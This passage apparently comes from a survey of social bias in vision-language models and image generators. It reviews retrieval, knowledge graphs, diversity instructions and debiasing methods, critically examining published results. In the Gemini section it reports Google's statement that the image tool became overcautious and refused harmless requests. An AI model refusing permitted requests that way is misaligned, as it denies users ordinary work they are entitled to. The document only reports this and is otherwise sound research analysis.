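In a second test, which did use the answers, Zhang and colleagues divided VQA-CP into questions related to men and questions related to women, and trained the systems on data in which 63 per cent of the examples were male. Prophet answered 54.8 per cent of the male questions and 50.4 per cent of the female ones correctly, a gap of 4.4 points. GRACE reached 57.6 and 56.7 per cent, narrowing the gap to 0.9 points while improving accuracy for both groups.

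It is less clear that outside knowledge closed the accuracy gap between men and women. The comparison does not separate the effects of the knowledge, the fairness terms and the choice of solved questions. LXMERT, an older model without GPT-3, had a similar gap of 4.4 points. Two standard methods for correcting skewed training data cut that gap to 1.1 points and raised accuracy to 58.4 per cent for men and 57.3 per cent for women. A gap this small is therefore possible without retrieved knowledge. The test also measures only accuracy, so it does not show whether the wrong answers followed stereotypes.

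GRACE can also work with a model that takes the image as input. With LLaVA-1.5 in place of GPT-3, it was slightly more accurate than Prophet on all three sets, but Zhang and colleagues give no bias scores for this version in their main results.

### Newer systems with knowledge graphs

In 2026, researchers continued to connect knowledge graphs to vision-language models, mainly to improve accuracy. *SmoGVLM* (Mondal, Singh and Panda, 2026) compares a picture and question with ConceptNet's triples and selects the closest matches, up to 200 nodes. A small network converts these into vectors, which the model receives along with the picture and text. This raised a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model's accuracy on school science questions from 69.4 to 86.9 per cent. On A-OKVQA, which asks about everyday scenes, the gain was only 0.2 points.

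Mondal and colleagues did not test for social bias, although such a test is important because they used ConceptNet as a source. A search for triples related to a picture of a lawyer could retrieve ConceptNet's triple about dishonest lawyers. The graph's high score on science questions does not show whether this happened.

*KG-ViP* (Li, Ke and colleagues, 2026) combines a scene graph, which records what is visible, such as (man, holding, cup), with a commonsense graph, which supplies background facts. To identify the man in a still from the film *Inception*, the system compares his part of the picture with portraits stored in the commonsense graph, then merges his entry in the scene graph with the matching one. Li and colleagues evaluate the system on visual question answering. The merging step is worth testing separately for people, because an error would attach one person's facts to another.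 Someone missing from the graph could not be matched correctly, and women and people from outside Europe and North America are more often missing from Wikidata.

The model can also receive the graph as a picture. *Graph Visualizations in Prompts for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2026) compares how well vision-language models answer questions of varying complexity when they receive the graph as text alone and when they receive both the text and a picture of it.

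GRACE appears to be the only one of these graph-based systems with a published test of social bias. Jung and Wang tested bias in models that read images after supplying encyclopedia text, and Xiang and colleagues did so after supplying captioned examples, but neither study used a knowledge graph. There is still no clear evidence on whether a knowledge graph makes such models more or less biased about a person in a photograph.

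### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment would use pairs of photographs that differ only in the person's apparent gender or race, with the same uniform, pose and background. The same model would answer the same questions about each photograph in several conditions.

| Material given with the photograph | What it would test |
|---|---|
| None | The model's existing bias |
| Unrelated text of the same length | The effect of competition for attention |
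| Neutral facts about the profession | The effect of relevant knowledge |
| The same facts as triples from a knowledge graph | The effect of structure |
| A stereotype, or its reversal | The effect of biased knowledge |

The test should include questions that the picture answers, such as who is holding the phone, and questions that it doesn't, such as which person is better at the job. For the second kind, the model should be free to answer "unknown" or use a neutral pronoun. If unrelated text led to as many wrong answers as the neutral facts did, the likely cause would be competition for attention. If only the stereotypes had that effect, the likely cause would be their content.

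The results should include correction and degradation rates for each group, because the errors amount to a social bias only if their rates differ between groups. If each group had 1,000 initially correct answers, degradation rates of 5 per cent for men and 8 per cent for women would be hard to attribute to chance. But FACET has 52 categories, so each category would have only about 19 of those answers per group, too few to tell whether female drummers fare worse than female guitarists.

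## Facts and reference images in image generation

Unlike a model that answers questions about a photograph, an image generator has to invent the people it shows. Outside knowledge can influence who appears in the picture. A system can look up facts and use them to rewrite the user's request, or retrieve photographs and have the generator copy features of the people in them.

### Why Google paused Gemini's pictures of people

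In February 2024, about three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes the outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people.

According to Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for football players may not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Google said the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

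Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked. A simple way to get a similar effect is a diversity instruction, which is text added to an image request to make the people shown more varied in gender or race. An instruction that improves pictures of doctors can make pictures of Vikings inaccurate, because it contains no information about who the Vikings were.

### What diversity instructions do to accuracy

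Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this effect with 756 historical cases, 600 on race and 156 on gender. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed the cases, each naming an event and a group of participants, and a program searched Wikipedia for passages about who took part. GPT-4o then used the passages to label which racial or gender groups were involved and which was the largest. Two people checked 130 cases and found about 93 per cent of the labels correct.

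The generator had to draw the faces of representative participants. A classifier called FairFace then assigned each face to one of seven racial groups and one of two genders. Four scores compare the picture with the historical labels:

- **Dominant demographic accuracy** is the share of all possible groups for which the picture is right about whether that group is the largest.
- **Involved demographic accuracy** is the share for which it is right about whether the group appears at all.
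- **Involved demographic F1** combines separate scores for the groups that should appear and those that should not.
- **Factual diversity divergence** is the number of groups in the picture minus the number in the labels, divided by the number of possible groups. A positive value means too much variety.

Suppose only white people took part in an event, but the picture shows mostly white people with some Black and East Asian people. Dominant accuracy is then 100 per cent, involved accuracy is 5/7 or 71 per cent, and divergence is 2/7 or 29 per cent.

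The table shows the results for race with DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator.

| Request to DALL-E 3 | Dominant accuracy | Involved accuracy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 77.38% | 64.90% | 18.98% |
| "From diverse racial groups" | 72.29% | 56.63% | 28.44% |
| Same instruction, with step-by-step reasoning | 77.94% | 64.81% | 21.08% |
| Same instruction, with facts from a language model's memory | 80.03% | 66.09% | 21.95% |
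| Same instruction, with facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 78.18% | 68.55% | 14.95% |

The instruction made the pictures more varied and less accurate. On average, DALL-E 3 got 2.5 of the seven groups wrong without the instruction, 3.0 with it, and 2.2 with both the instruction and retrieved facts. A differently worded instruction had almost the same effect. It lowered involved accuracy to 56.39 per cent, and adding retrieved facts raised it to 69.46 per cent. Stable Diffusion 2.0 lost less accuracy, about 3 to 5 points.

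Dominant accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a picture with the wrong largest group still scores 71 per cent. Only the picture's largest group and the labels' largest group count as errors, and the other five of the seven groups count as correct. Picking one group at random as the largest would score about 76 per cent on average, close to DALL-E 3's score without any instruction, though ties for the largest group make the comparison inexact.

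More variety often reduced accuracy, but not always. The instructions made DALL-E 3's pictures more varied in 55 per cent of the race cases, and accuracy fell in 64 per cent of those. In some of the cases where accuracy did not fall, the original picture may have left out a group that really took part.

The gender results are less reliable. DALL-E 3's four gender scores under the "diverse groups" instruction are identical to Stable Diffusion's, which is probably a copying error. It may also affect the paper's main figure, a 182 per cent average increase in divergence.

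### How much of the gain comes from retrieval?

In the version with retrieval, a language model reads the Wikipedia passages and adds a description of who took part to the image request. This raised involved accuracy by 11.9 points under the first instruction, while step-by-step reasoning without retrieval raised it by 8.2 points. Under the other instruction, reasoning alone produced half the gain that retrieval did. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having a language model consider the request before DALL-E 3 draws the image. However, reasoning alone was unreliable. Wan and colleagues found that the language model could work out that only men took part in an event and then plan to add women anyway.

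The answer key and the retrieved facts both come from Wikipedia, and the system used the same method to search for both. The test therefore measures how well a picture matches Wikipedia, which has large gaps in its coverage of people. If the passages leave out a group that took part, a picture without that group counts as accurate. An answer key compiled by historians from other sources would make the test stronger.

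Wan and colleagues tested retrieved facts only together with a diversity instruction and only on historical requests. Facts might work just as well without the instruction. Facts might also reduce variety where users want it, for example if a system looked up the demographics of doctors and drew only the largest group.

### When history settles the answer

A system needs to recognise which requests have a factual answer. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 requests. Twenty were open, such as "farmer", 20 had a fixed gender, such as "pope", and 20 had a fixed race, such as "samurai". The researchers checked the fixed attributes against sources such as Wikipedia and Wikidata. A Wikidata query, for instance, lists every king of France with his recorded gender.

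Nine image generators were scored on precision, which falls when a picture shows a group that does not belong, and recall, which falls when the pictures leave out a group that does. Most had high precision but low recall, so they rarely drew a female pope but often drew only one type of person when the request allowed many. Adobe's Firefly had the best recall but made more errors when the facts determined who should appear. It still had the highest combined score, so that score alone would have hidden these errors, which are the kind Gemini made.

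The best remedy was to have Llama 3 decide which attributes a request leaves open and rewrite the request accordingly. This improved both precision and recall in Stable Diffusion 3.5, whereas adding genders and races at random lowered precision. Llama 3 relied on what it had learned in training, so external knowledge provided the reference answers but was not used in the remedy.

Some of the fixed answers are open to dispute. "Actress" implies a woman, and the Catholic Church allows only men to become pope. But Friedrich and colleagues also treat "president of the United States" as male because no woman has held the office. This is accurate for pictures of past presidents, but a future president could be a woman. Kraft and Usbeck warned against drawing the same inference from a knowledge graph that lists only male presidents.

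Many historical scenes have no reliable record. *Synthetic History* (2025) examined pictures of general activities in different periods and could not establish a factual baseline for all of them, so it used a language model's estimates of who would have taken part. It acknowledges that these estimates bring in the model's biases. A system that retrieved such estimates as facts could replace the image generator's stereotypes with the language model's.

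### Retrieving cultural knowledge

Retrieval can also help with clothing, food and customs that generators draw badly. *Culture-TRIP* (2025) looks up a cultural item on Wikipedia, and elsewhere on the web if the article lacks detail. A language model uses the text to rewrite the prompt, scores the result on five criteria and revises it. *FAGER* (Lim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) instead uses facts after generation. It turns them into questions about the finished image, and a vision-language model's answers show what needs correcting.

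*Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ORIG, a system that retrieves both text and pictures. ORIG breaks a request into smaller questions, searches the web, filters the results and repeats this until it has enough information. The image generator then receives a longer description and about two reference images. GPT-5 judged the generated pictures by answering 4,093 true-or-false questions about their details. The table shows accuracy in two of the ten subject areas.

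| Subject and generator | Request alone | With GPT-5's own knowledge | With ORIG's retrieved material |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 22.3% | 30.7% | 42.0% |
| People, GPT-Image-1 | 20.2% | 30.0% | 41.0% |
| People, Qwen-Image | 16.7% | 26.4% | 29.7% |
| Culture, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 42.5% | 50.7% | 50.5% |
| Culture, GPT-Image-1 | 35.1% | 45.5% | 49.5% |
| Culture, Qwen-Image | 30.2% | 34.5% | 45.5% |

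Retrieval clearly helped with people, but on culture Gemini did as well when GPT-5 expanded the request from memory as it did with retrieval. Scores in the first column are low partly because the researchers had removed requests that models could already handle without looking anything up. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) proposes that image generators often hold cultural knowledge but fail to use it when a request contains only a noun. If so, a more detailed request could help even when it adds no new facts.

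These figures measure accuracy, not social bias. Tian and colleagues do not compare cultures, so the average could rise even if pictures of less documented cultures did not improve. A picture can also show objects accurately but misrepresent people. In *CuRe* (2025), one rater objected that a picture of Kaapse Klopse, a carnival tradition in Cape Town, showed someone of the wrong race, while another rater found it accurate.

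Some commercial image generators already include search. Google's *Image generation with Gemini (aka Nano Banana)* lists grounding through Google Search as a feature of Gemini 3 Pro Image. No published study appears to compare the people in the model's images with search on and off.

### Photographs as references

Shrestha, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *FairRAG*, used retrieved photographs specifically to make generated people more varied. They left Stable Diffusion 2.1 unchanged and trained one small additional layer. CLIP first converts a reference photograph into a vector v. The new layer H then converts v into H(v), which has the same form as an encoded word, and the generator receives

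(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, H(v)),

where the w's are the encoded words of the request. During training, every photograph had the caption "Photo of a person". The layer therefore had to convey what the caption left out, including age, gender and skin tone.

Plain retrieval selects the photographs whose vectors are closest to the request's vector. If most photographs of doctors in the collection show men, most of the references will too, and the generator will copy them. Photograph collections can be skewed in the same way as training data such as LAION-400M, so this method can replace one bias with another.

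FairRAG corrects for this in four steps:

1. It adds "with any age, gender, skin tone" to the search and retrieves 250 candidates.
2. It gives each combination of age, gender and skin tone a weight that is higher if its parts are rare among the candidates.
3. It uses the weights to choose 20 photographs, one for each picture.
4. It adds an instruction to the request to copy the age, gender and skin tone of the reference.

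The weight for a combination g is

w = 1 / Σ (m_a / n_a),

where the sum runs over age, gender and skin tone. For each attribute a, m_a is how often g's value occurs among the different combinations in the candidates, and n_a is the number of possible values. Suppose the candidates include 16 different combinations of age, gender and skin tone, of which 12 are male and 4 female, and 10 are in their twenties and 2 in their sixties. There are two possible genders and six age groups. If the sum leaves out skin tone for simplicity, a man in his twenties has a weight of 1/(12/2 + 10/6) = 0.13. A woman in her sixties has a weight of 1/(4/2 + 2/6) = 0.43, so FairRAG is about three times as likely to choose her combination.

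The researchers measured diversity with normalised entropy,

D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n,

where pᵢ is the share of pictures showing group i and n is the number of groups. The score is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and 1 if all groups have equal shares. They tested 80 requests, mostly for occupations.

| | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Groups named in the request | Plain retrieval | FairRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
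| Gender diversity | 0.273 | 0.766 | 0.582 | 0.800 |
| Age diversity | 0.220 | 0.426 | 0.417 | 0.559 |
| Skin tone diversity | 0.224 | 0.334 | 0.439 | 0.416 |
| All three combined | 0.188 | 0.341 | 0.374 | 0.438 |
| Image quality (FID, lower is better) | 85.3 | 74.1 | 49.4 | 51.8 |
| Match with the request (CLIP score) | 0.142 | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.146 |

Even plain retrieval doubled combined diversity, because the photographs, though skewed, were more varied than the generator's own pictures. Balancing the references further improved gender and age diversity, but skin-tone diversity fell slightly. That drop may be noise, since the paper reports two different scores for plain retrieval on gender, 0.582 and 0.562. Zhao and colleagues found the same effect in text, where balanced political statements made Llama's answers more balanced.

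For gender, a 95-to-5 split scores about 0.29 and a 76-to-24 split about 0.80, so FairRAG's images were much more balanced but still uneven. Naming a gender in each text request, without using photographs, did nearly as well, at 0.766. Photographs made more difference for skin tone, perhaps because the text requests used only three broad descriptions, such as "dark-skinned". The retrieved photographs scored 0.902 for gender and 0.526 for skin tone, so the generator did not reproduce all of their variety.

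FID, which scores picture quality by comparing generated pictures with real photographs, improved greatly with retrieval, though copying from photographs may itself improve the score. The CLIP score hardly changed. By contrast, a diversity instruction similar to those that Wan and colleagues tested raised combined diversity to 0.333 but worsened FID to 93.9 and the CLIP score to 0.132. The instruction also sometimes produced a grid of small pictures instead of a single picture.

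Shrestha and colleagues used CLIP both to encode the references and to label the gender of the generated people. If CLIP associates long hair with women, the system could copy long hair from a reference, and CLIP would then label the generated person a woman because of it. Having people label a sample of the images would show how much this affects the results. The requests also did not include historical figures. A system that chose equally varied references for "a medieval pope" would repeat Gemini's mistake, so it would need to check the facts before balancing the references.

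### Which people should an open request show?

Image generators still have strong defaults when a prompt doesn't describe the person to draw. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 pictures with prompts such as "a person" and "someone". A classifier labelled 96 per cent of the people white. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women 94 per cent of the time, while GPT Image 1.5 drew men 71 per cent of the time. GPT Image 1.5's results varied with the wording. It drew men 99 per cent of the time for "a human being" but women 73 per cent of the time for "someone".

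Most people would agree that these defaults are too narrow, but they would disagree about what should replace them. One option is to give each group an equal share of the images. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) takes a 1:1 gender ratio as its standard and finds significant deviations in more than 110 of 120 combinations of model and profession. For race, an equal share depends on how many groups are listed, and would be 14 per cent with FairFace's seven racial groups but 25 per cent with four.

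*KG-FairDiff* (2026) aims for equal demographic shares using a knowledge graph of about 1,200 triples, which cover stereotypes, their reversals and cultural customs. The system retrieves the five triples closest to a request and has GPT-4o use them to rewrite it. GPT-4o then scores the new version, and if the score is too low, the system repeats the process up to five times. The table shows how far the racial shares in the generated images were from equal before and after rewriting, with 0 meaning exactly equal.

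| Generator | Average within each request | All pictures together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.13 → 0.17 | 0.12 → 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.20 → 0.18 | 0.15 → 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.14 → 0.17 |
| Zimage | 0.29 → 0.21 | 0.18 → 0.20 |
| Qwen-VL-2512 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.30 → 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.27 → 0.23 | 0.24 → 0.21 |
| Stable Diffusion Lightning | 0.22 → 0.19 | 0.19 → 0.16 |

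Racial bias fell for five generators and rose for one when measured within requests, but fell for three and rose for four when measured across all pictures. The two columns can differ because opposite biases cancel out when the pictures are pooled, as they did across topics in Park and colleagues' study. The first column is more informative for a user who asks for a picture of a nurse, although it is based on only ten pictures per request.

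GPT-Image-1 shows a bias shift, in which its age bias fell from 0.20 to 0.15 within requests while its racial bias rose. The paper also lists an eighth generator, GPT-5-image, but all its figures are identical to GPT-Image-1's. The researchers did not test GPT-4o's rewriting without the graph, so the improvements may not come from the triples.

Present statistics are another possible target. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, compared pictures from three generators with US census data for 150 occupations, places and surnames. They used the total variation distance,

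TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where P(x) and Q(x) are a group's shares of the pictures and of the census figures. The average was 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 Fast, so about 31 of every 100 pictures would have to show someone from a different group to match the census. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest away, at 0.45, but it also produced the widest range of skin tones. It drew more Asian people than the US figures would suggest, which could bring it closer to the world's population. Some of these distances are uncertain because the classifier and the human raters often disagreed about who looked Hispanic.

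A third standard is the local population. Mucher and colleagues suggest that a school district might want pictures that reflect its own area, or that show more equal representation than exists today. They cite a figure of 5 per cent for the share of US lawyers who are Black. If a generator drew 10 Black lawyers in 100 pictures for a school in a district where 40 per cent of residents are Black, that share would be twice the national figure for lawyers but only a quarter of the local figure for residents.

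| Standard | Black lawyers expected per 100 pictures | Verdict on the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Present share of US lawyers | 5 | 5 too many |
| Equal shares of four groups | 25 | 15 too few |
| Population of the district | 40 | 30 too few |

Retrieval can supply the 5 and the 40, but which row to use depends on the purpose of the picture, much as the choice between equal treatment and difference awareness depends on the question. An illustration for a report on the legal profession should probably reflect the present workforce, but there may be good reason for a careers poster not to.

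Some requests narrow the choice of racial target. "A person from Baltimore" refers to a real population, and Imagen 4 Fast drew a far higher share of white people for it than the census reports. "A Black teacher in a classroom", one of Raghavan's examples, leaves no choice because the user has specified the teacher's race.

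## Debiasing the model without outside knowledge

Developers can also reduce bias without documents, graphs or reference pictures, by changing the model's vectors, weights or internal activity. FAST does this for a list of stereotypes. Other methods don't need a list, and researchers have tested several of them on models that handle images. Outside knowledge is worth adding to reduce bias only if it works better than these methods or does something they can't.

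### Removing gender from CLIP's vectors

If a vector u of length 1 points from "woman" towards "man", projection removes that direction from any other vector x:

x′ = x − (x · u)u.

Suppose u is (1, 0), "man" is (0.6, 0.8), "woman" is (−0.6, 0.8) and "secretary" is (−0.28, 0.96). The cosine similarity of "secretary" is 0.94 with "woman" and 0.60 with "man". After projection, the first coordinate of every vector is 0, so "secretary" is equally close to both. But "man" and "woman" are now identical, so a search for a female secretary would have no gender information to use. Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates, so removing one direction does less damage.

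Biased-prompts, an early method of this type, calculates the directions from texts that name a group and changes only the text vectors. In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that this harms CLIP's ability to match text with images. If a photograph of a female dancer and its caption both have the vector (0.6, 0.8), their similarity is 1. Removing the first number from the caption's vector alone lowers the similarity to 0.8, while removing it from both vectors keeps the similarity at 1.

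Making the same change to CLIP's text and image vectors may fail to debias them, because the two have different biases. In association tests, the image vectors linked men with careers, while the text vectors had significant biases about race and about the link between gender and science. An earlier method, CLIP-clip, finds the coordinates that carry the most information about gender in the image vectors and deletes them from the text vectors too, where they may not carry the bias.

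Zhang and colleagues instead train a small network to estimate the biased part of each vector, which they then subtract. One training loss makes the estimated biases in text and images similar. Another makes the vectors for captions such as "a male dancer" and "a female dancer" more similar while preserving their matches with images. The table shows the results for gender in one version of CLIP, with FairFace portraits as the training data. MaxSkew is the largest Skew for any group, averaged over searches.

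| | Original CLIP | Biased-prompts | CLIP-clip | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSkew, FairFace (faces) | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.103 | 0.080 |
| MaxSkew, FACET (whole people) | 0.478 | 0.460 | 0.478 | 0.446 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 68.31% | 65.07% | 68.00% | 68.05% |

The new method lost almost no accuracy. However, it reduced bias by 63 per cent on portraits like those used in training and by only 7 per cent on FACET's photographs of whole people, which are closer to what users search for. Zhang and colleagues say that earlier methods greatly compromise CLIP's abilities, but one of them, CLIP-clip, lost only 0.3 points here, though it lost 3.8 in another version of CLIP. Aligning the two biases mattered less for gender than for age. Without the alignment loss term, MaxSkew for gender still fell to 0.095, but for age it rose from 0.657 to 0.691.

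### Why a few coordinates are not enough

Zhao and colleagues, who found that CLIP's coordinates for gender and race overlap, also tested whether replacing such coordinates removes information about gender and race. They used SFID, which overwrites the 100 most revealing of 512 coordinates with neutral averages, and then trained a linear classifier to predict each attribute from the altered vectors.

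Their alternative finds directions that can cut across all the coordinates. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction that the classifier used, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats. If the rows of U are the directions found in this way, the new vector is

x′ = x(I − UᵀU),

which is the earlier formula for several directions at once. The method then gives every vector the same neutral value along the removed directions, so that the vectors stay in the range the model expects.

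| Change to the vectors | Gender predicted | Race predicted | Age predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 100 gender coordinates replaced | 94.0% | 71.3% | 59.9% |
| 5 gender directions removed | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| 10 gender directions removed | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| 10 age directions removed | 55.5% | 30.8% | 29.6% |
| Guessing | 50% | 14.3% | 11.1% |

Replacing coordinates left gender almost as easy to predict as before, so gender information must be spread more widely. Removing ten gender directions hid most of it without affecting race or age. Age was much harder to isolate, and removing ten age directions hid gender even better than removing ten gender directions did.

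The effect on behaviour was smaller. When this version of CLIP was used to recognise occupations in FACET, removing five directions lowered the average difference between groups from 11.6 to 9.9 points and accuracy from 52.2 to 51.3 per cent. Replacing coordinates lowered the difference to 10.2 points, within the margin of error of the other result. Clothes and settings may still reveal gender in ways that a linear classifier misses. Some of the difference may also be correct, if the men and women in FACET have different occupations.

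Zhao and colleagues also applied projection to the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. For requests that named an occupation but no gender, the more common gender's average share of the pictures fell from 83 to 79 per cent. Requests that did name a gender produced the wrong one in 0.8 per cent of pictures, down from 2.4 per cent, so projection left enough information for the generator to follow them. On the same test, the figures for an older method, DeAR, imply that it produced the wrong gender in about 89 per cent of pictures when the request named one gender and in none when it named the other.

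*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that sets a mathematical limit on how much general ability the model can lose.

### Fine-tuning on counterfactual pictures

For models that write answers, developers more often use fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* compares fine-tuning with learned prompts, written instructions and deleting parts of the network. Fine-tuning gave the best trade-off between reducing bias and preserving general ability. Fine-tuning the whole language model reduced bias more than LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, but it also harmed performance on other tasks more.

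The training loss in this comparison was

|p(yes) − 0.5| + |p(no) − 0.5|.

One question was whether the person in a portrait could work under pressure. The sensible answer would be "unsure", which was one of the options, but the loss is lowest when the model splits its probability equally between "yes" and "no" and gives none to "unsure". The model then treats men and women alike by guessing about both. The researchers chose this loss because the models rarely gave "unsure" much probability to begin with.

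In *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on counterfactual pictures, which show people of different groups with the same trait or role. They generated 60,000 pictures covering 18 concepts, such as "compassionate", "weapon user" and "good student", across two genders, two age groups and seven racial groups. Fine-tuning on these pictures reduced LLaVA's bias by 64 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an older set of 171,000 pictures that covered only occupations.

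A balanced set gives equal attention to cases that the model already favours, so Cheng and colleagues add two corrections. They show the model more examples of the combinations it neglects, and they multiply each example's loss by

e^(−Skew).

If women make up 80 per cent of the people a model labels as nurses but only half of the nurses in the pictures, the weights are 0.625 for women and 2.5 for men. A picture of a male nurse then counts four times as much as one of a female nurse.

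On FairFace portraits, ordinary fine-tuning reduced MaxSkew for Qwen-VL from 0.85 to 0.69, and fine-tuning with both corrections reduced it to 0.26. At 0.26, the most overrepresented group for a typical concept had about 1.3 times its expected share, down from about 2.3 times. The most underrepresented group rose from 20 to 46 per cent of its expected share. Across four models and three general tests, no score fell by more than about half a point. A training session took around 18 GPU hours.

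The test encourages stereotyping because its prompt asks the model to choose a trait "based on the race, gender, and age of the face" and doesn't let it decline. Training also rewards the model for calling someone belligerent when the picture came from a request for a belligerent person. The trained model spreads such judgements more evenly across groups, but it may be no less likely to make them. A test like *Melange*, which counts "unknown" answers, would show whether it makes fewer.

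### Hiding patients' groups from a medical model

In medicine, a biased model may write worse reports for some patients even when the text contains no stereotypes. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model for writing chest X-ray reports so that its internal representations contain less information about a patient's age, race and gender.

A small classifier first learns to predict the patient's group from the model's internal values h. The classifier then stays fixed while the model trains to lower

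average of log φ(aᵢ | hᵢ) − average of log φ(aᵢ | hⱼ),

where φ is the probability that the classifier gives to patient i's group aᵢ, and hⱼ comes from a different patient. With one woman and one man, the classifier might give "woman" a probability of 0.9 from the woman's X-ray and 0.1 from the man's, and make the same distinction for "man". The penalty is then log 0.9 − log 0.1 = 2.2. If the classifier can only guess, the penalty is 0. The usual training on reports continues at the same time, so that the model doesn't discard medical information along with the group.

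The table shows gaps in GREEN scores between patients who differ in one attribute but match on the other two. GREEN scores reports for clinically significant errors. LLaVA-Rad is an existing medical model.

| | Race gap | Age gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 6.30 | 17.28 | 3.54 |
| FairLLaVA, trained on age only | 6.37 | 14.88 | 3.03 |
| FairLLaVA, trained on all three | 4.78 | 12.89 | 2.74 |

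Training on all three attributes narrowed every gap by about a quarter. Training on age alone left the race gap unchanged on one measure of report quality and widened it from 3.59 to 4.12 on another. Side effects also appeared in text-only tests, though not all were harmful. Chand and colleagues observed both improvements and setbacks in untargeted categories. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026), training on gender and race also improved scores for religion and nationality, but it lowered one small model's CrowS-Pairs score from 58.2 to 46.2, past the ideal of 50.

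Bhosale and colleagues' main measure makes small gaps look important. It divides a model's overall score by 1 plus the gap, so at an overall score of 25, closing a 1-point gap doubles the adjusted score from 12.5 to 25. On a second collection of X-rays, PadChest, the adjusted score for age rose only from 1.22 to 1.27. Given the overall scores, this implies that the age gap in GREEN narrowed from about 32 points to 31. Reports may be easier to write for young patients, whose X-rays are more often normal, and hiding a patient's age would not change that.

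FairLLaVA did not lower the overall quality of reports on PadChest. Its main practical drawback is that it needs demographic labels for training, which many hospitals' records lack.

### Switching off units that respond to a group

A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, so deleting it to reduce bias can harm other abilities. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these things. It converts a vector from the network into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and learns to rebuild the original vector from that list. Ideally, each number stands for one recognisable feature.

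An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, use this technique in DeBiasLens:

1. They train an autoencoder on the vectors of faces or captions, without group labels.
2. With a labelled sample, they look for units that are active for at least 90 per cent of one group but don't meet that threshold for any other.
3. They set the most active of these units to zero and rebuild the vector, v̂.
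4. They mix the result with the original vector v, usually with α = 0.6, in the formula v′ = αv̂ + (1 − α)v.

Applying this to CLIP's text encoder lowered gender MaxSkew for occupation searches from 0.335 to 0.162. Bend-VLM, which adjusts each search separately, lowered it to 0.102. Biased-prompts raised it to 0.374, but had reduced gender bias when Zhang and colleagues tested it on the same portraits with different search phrases.

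A control experiment raises doubts about the explanation for gender. An and colleagues switched off random units in the image encoder's autoencoder for comparison.

| MaxSkew at α = 0.6 | Random units off | Matching units off |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| Age | 0.958 | 0.832 |
| Race | 0.610 | 0.558 |

Without DeBiasLens, gender MaxSkew was 0.188. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from passing the vector through the autoencoder, which probably loses some detail, and hardly any came from switching off the gender units. For age and race, the chosen units made a difference, but switching off the age units at full strength raised racial MaxSkew from 0.576 to 0.630.

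General ability fell sharply when α was high. On a test with ten easily recognised types of object, the image version's accuracy fell from 99.5 per cent to 97.5 per cent at α = 0.6 and to 59.1 per cent at α = 1. In InternVL2, a model that writes answers, DeBiasLens reduced the share of questions answered differently for men and women by 40 to 50 per cent, but average general performance fell by 4 to 10 points. On questions where "cannot be determined" was correct, accuracy rose from 83.8 to 86.7 per cent for gender and from 43.1 to 47.5 per cent for age. This is better evidence than equal answers alone, because it shows that the model gave fewer unsupported answers.

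### Strengthening what a model knows about bias

In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) describe KnowBias, a method that increases the activity of certain units in a model instead of reducing it. The idea is that a model may recognise a statement as prejudiced and still make similar statements itself. KnowBias uses only the model's own knowledge, and it was tested only on text models.

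The researchers ask 45 yes-or-no questions, such as whether race influences problem-solving skills, and calculate how much each unit contributes to the right answer. They then multiply the activity of the most consistently useful units by a fixed number whenever the model runs. Scaling units found with questions about race also improved gender scores on StereoSet, where ICAT rose from 70.0 to 85.5 for a small Llama model. Scaling random units had much less effect.

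The results for Llama 3.1 8B were less consistent. Its CrowS-Pairs score for race improved from 61.3 to 53.6, but its score for religion worsened from 57.3 to 62.1. Accuracy on four general tests fell by 2 to 4 points. Pan and colleagues flag only relative losses of at least 5 per cent, and four of KnowBias's losses across three models were between 4.8 and 5 per cent.

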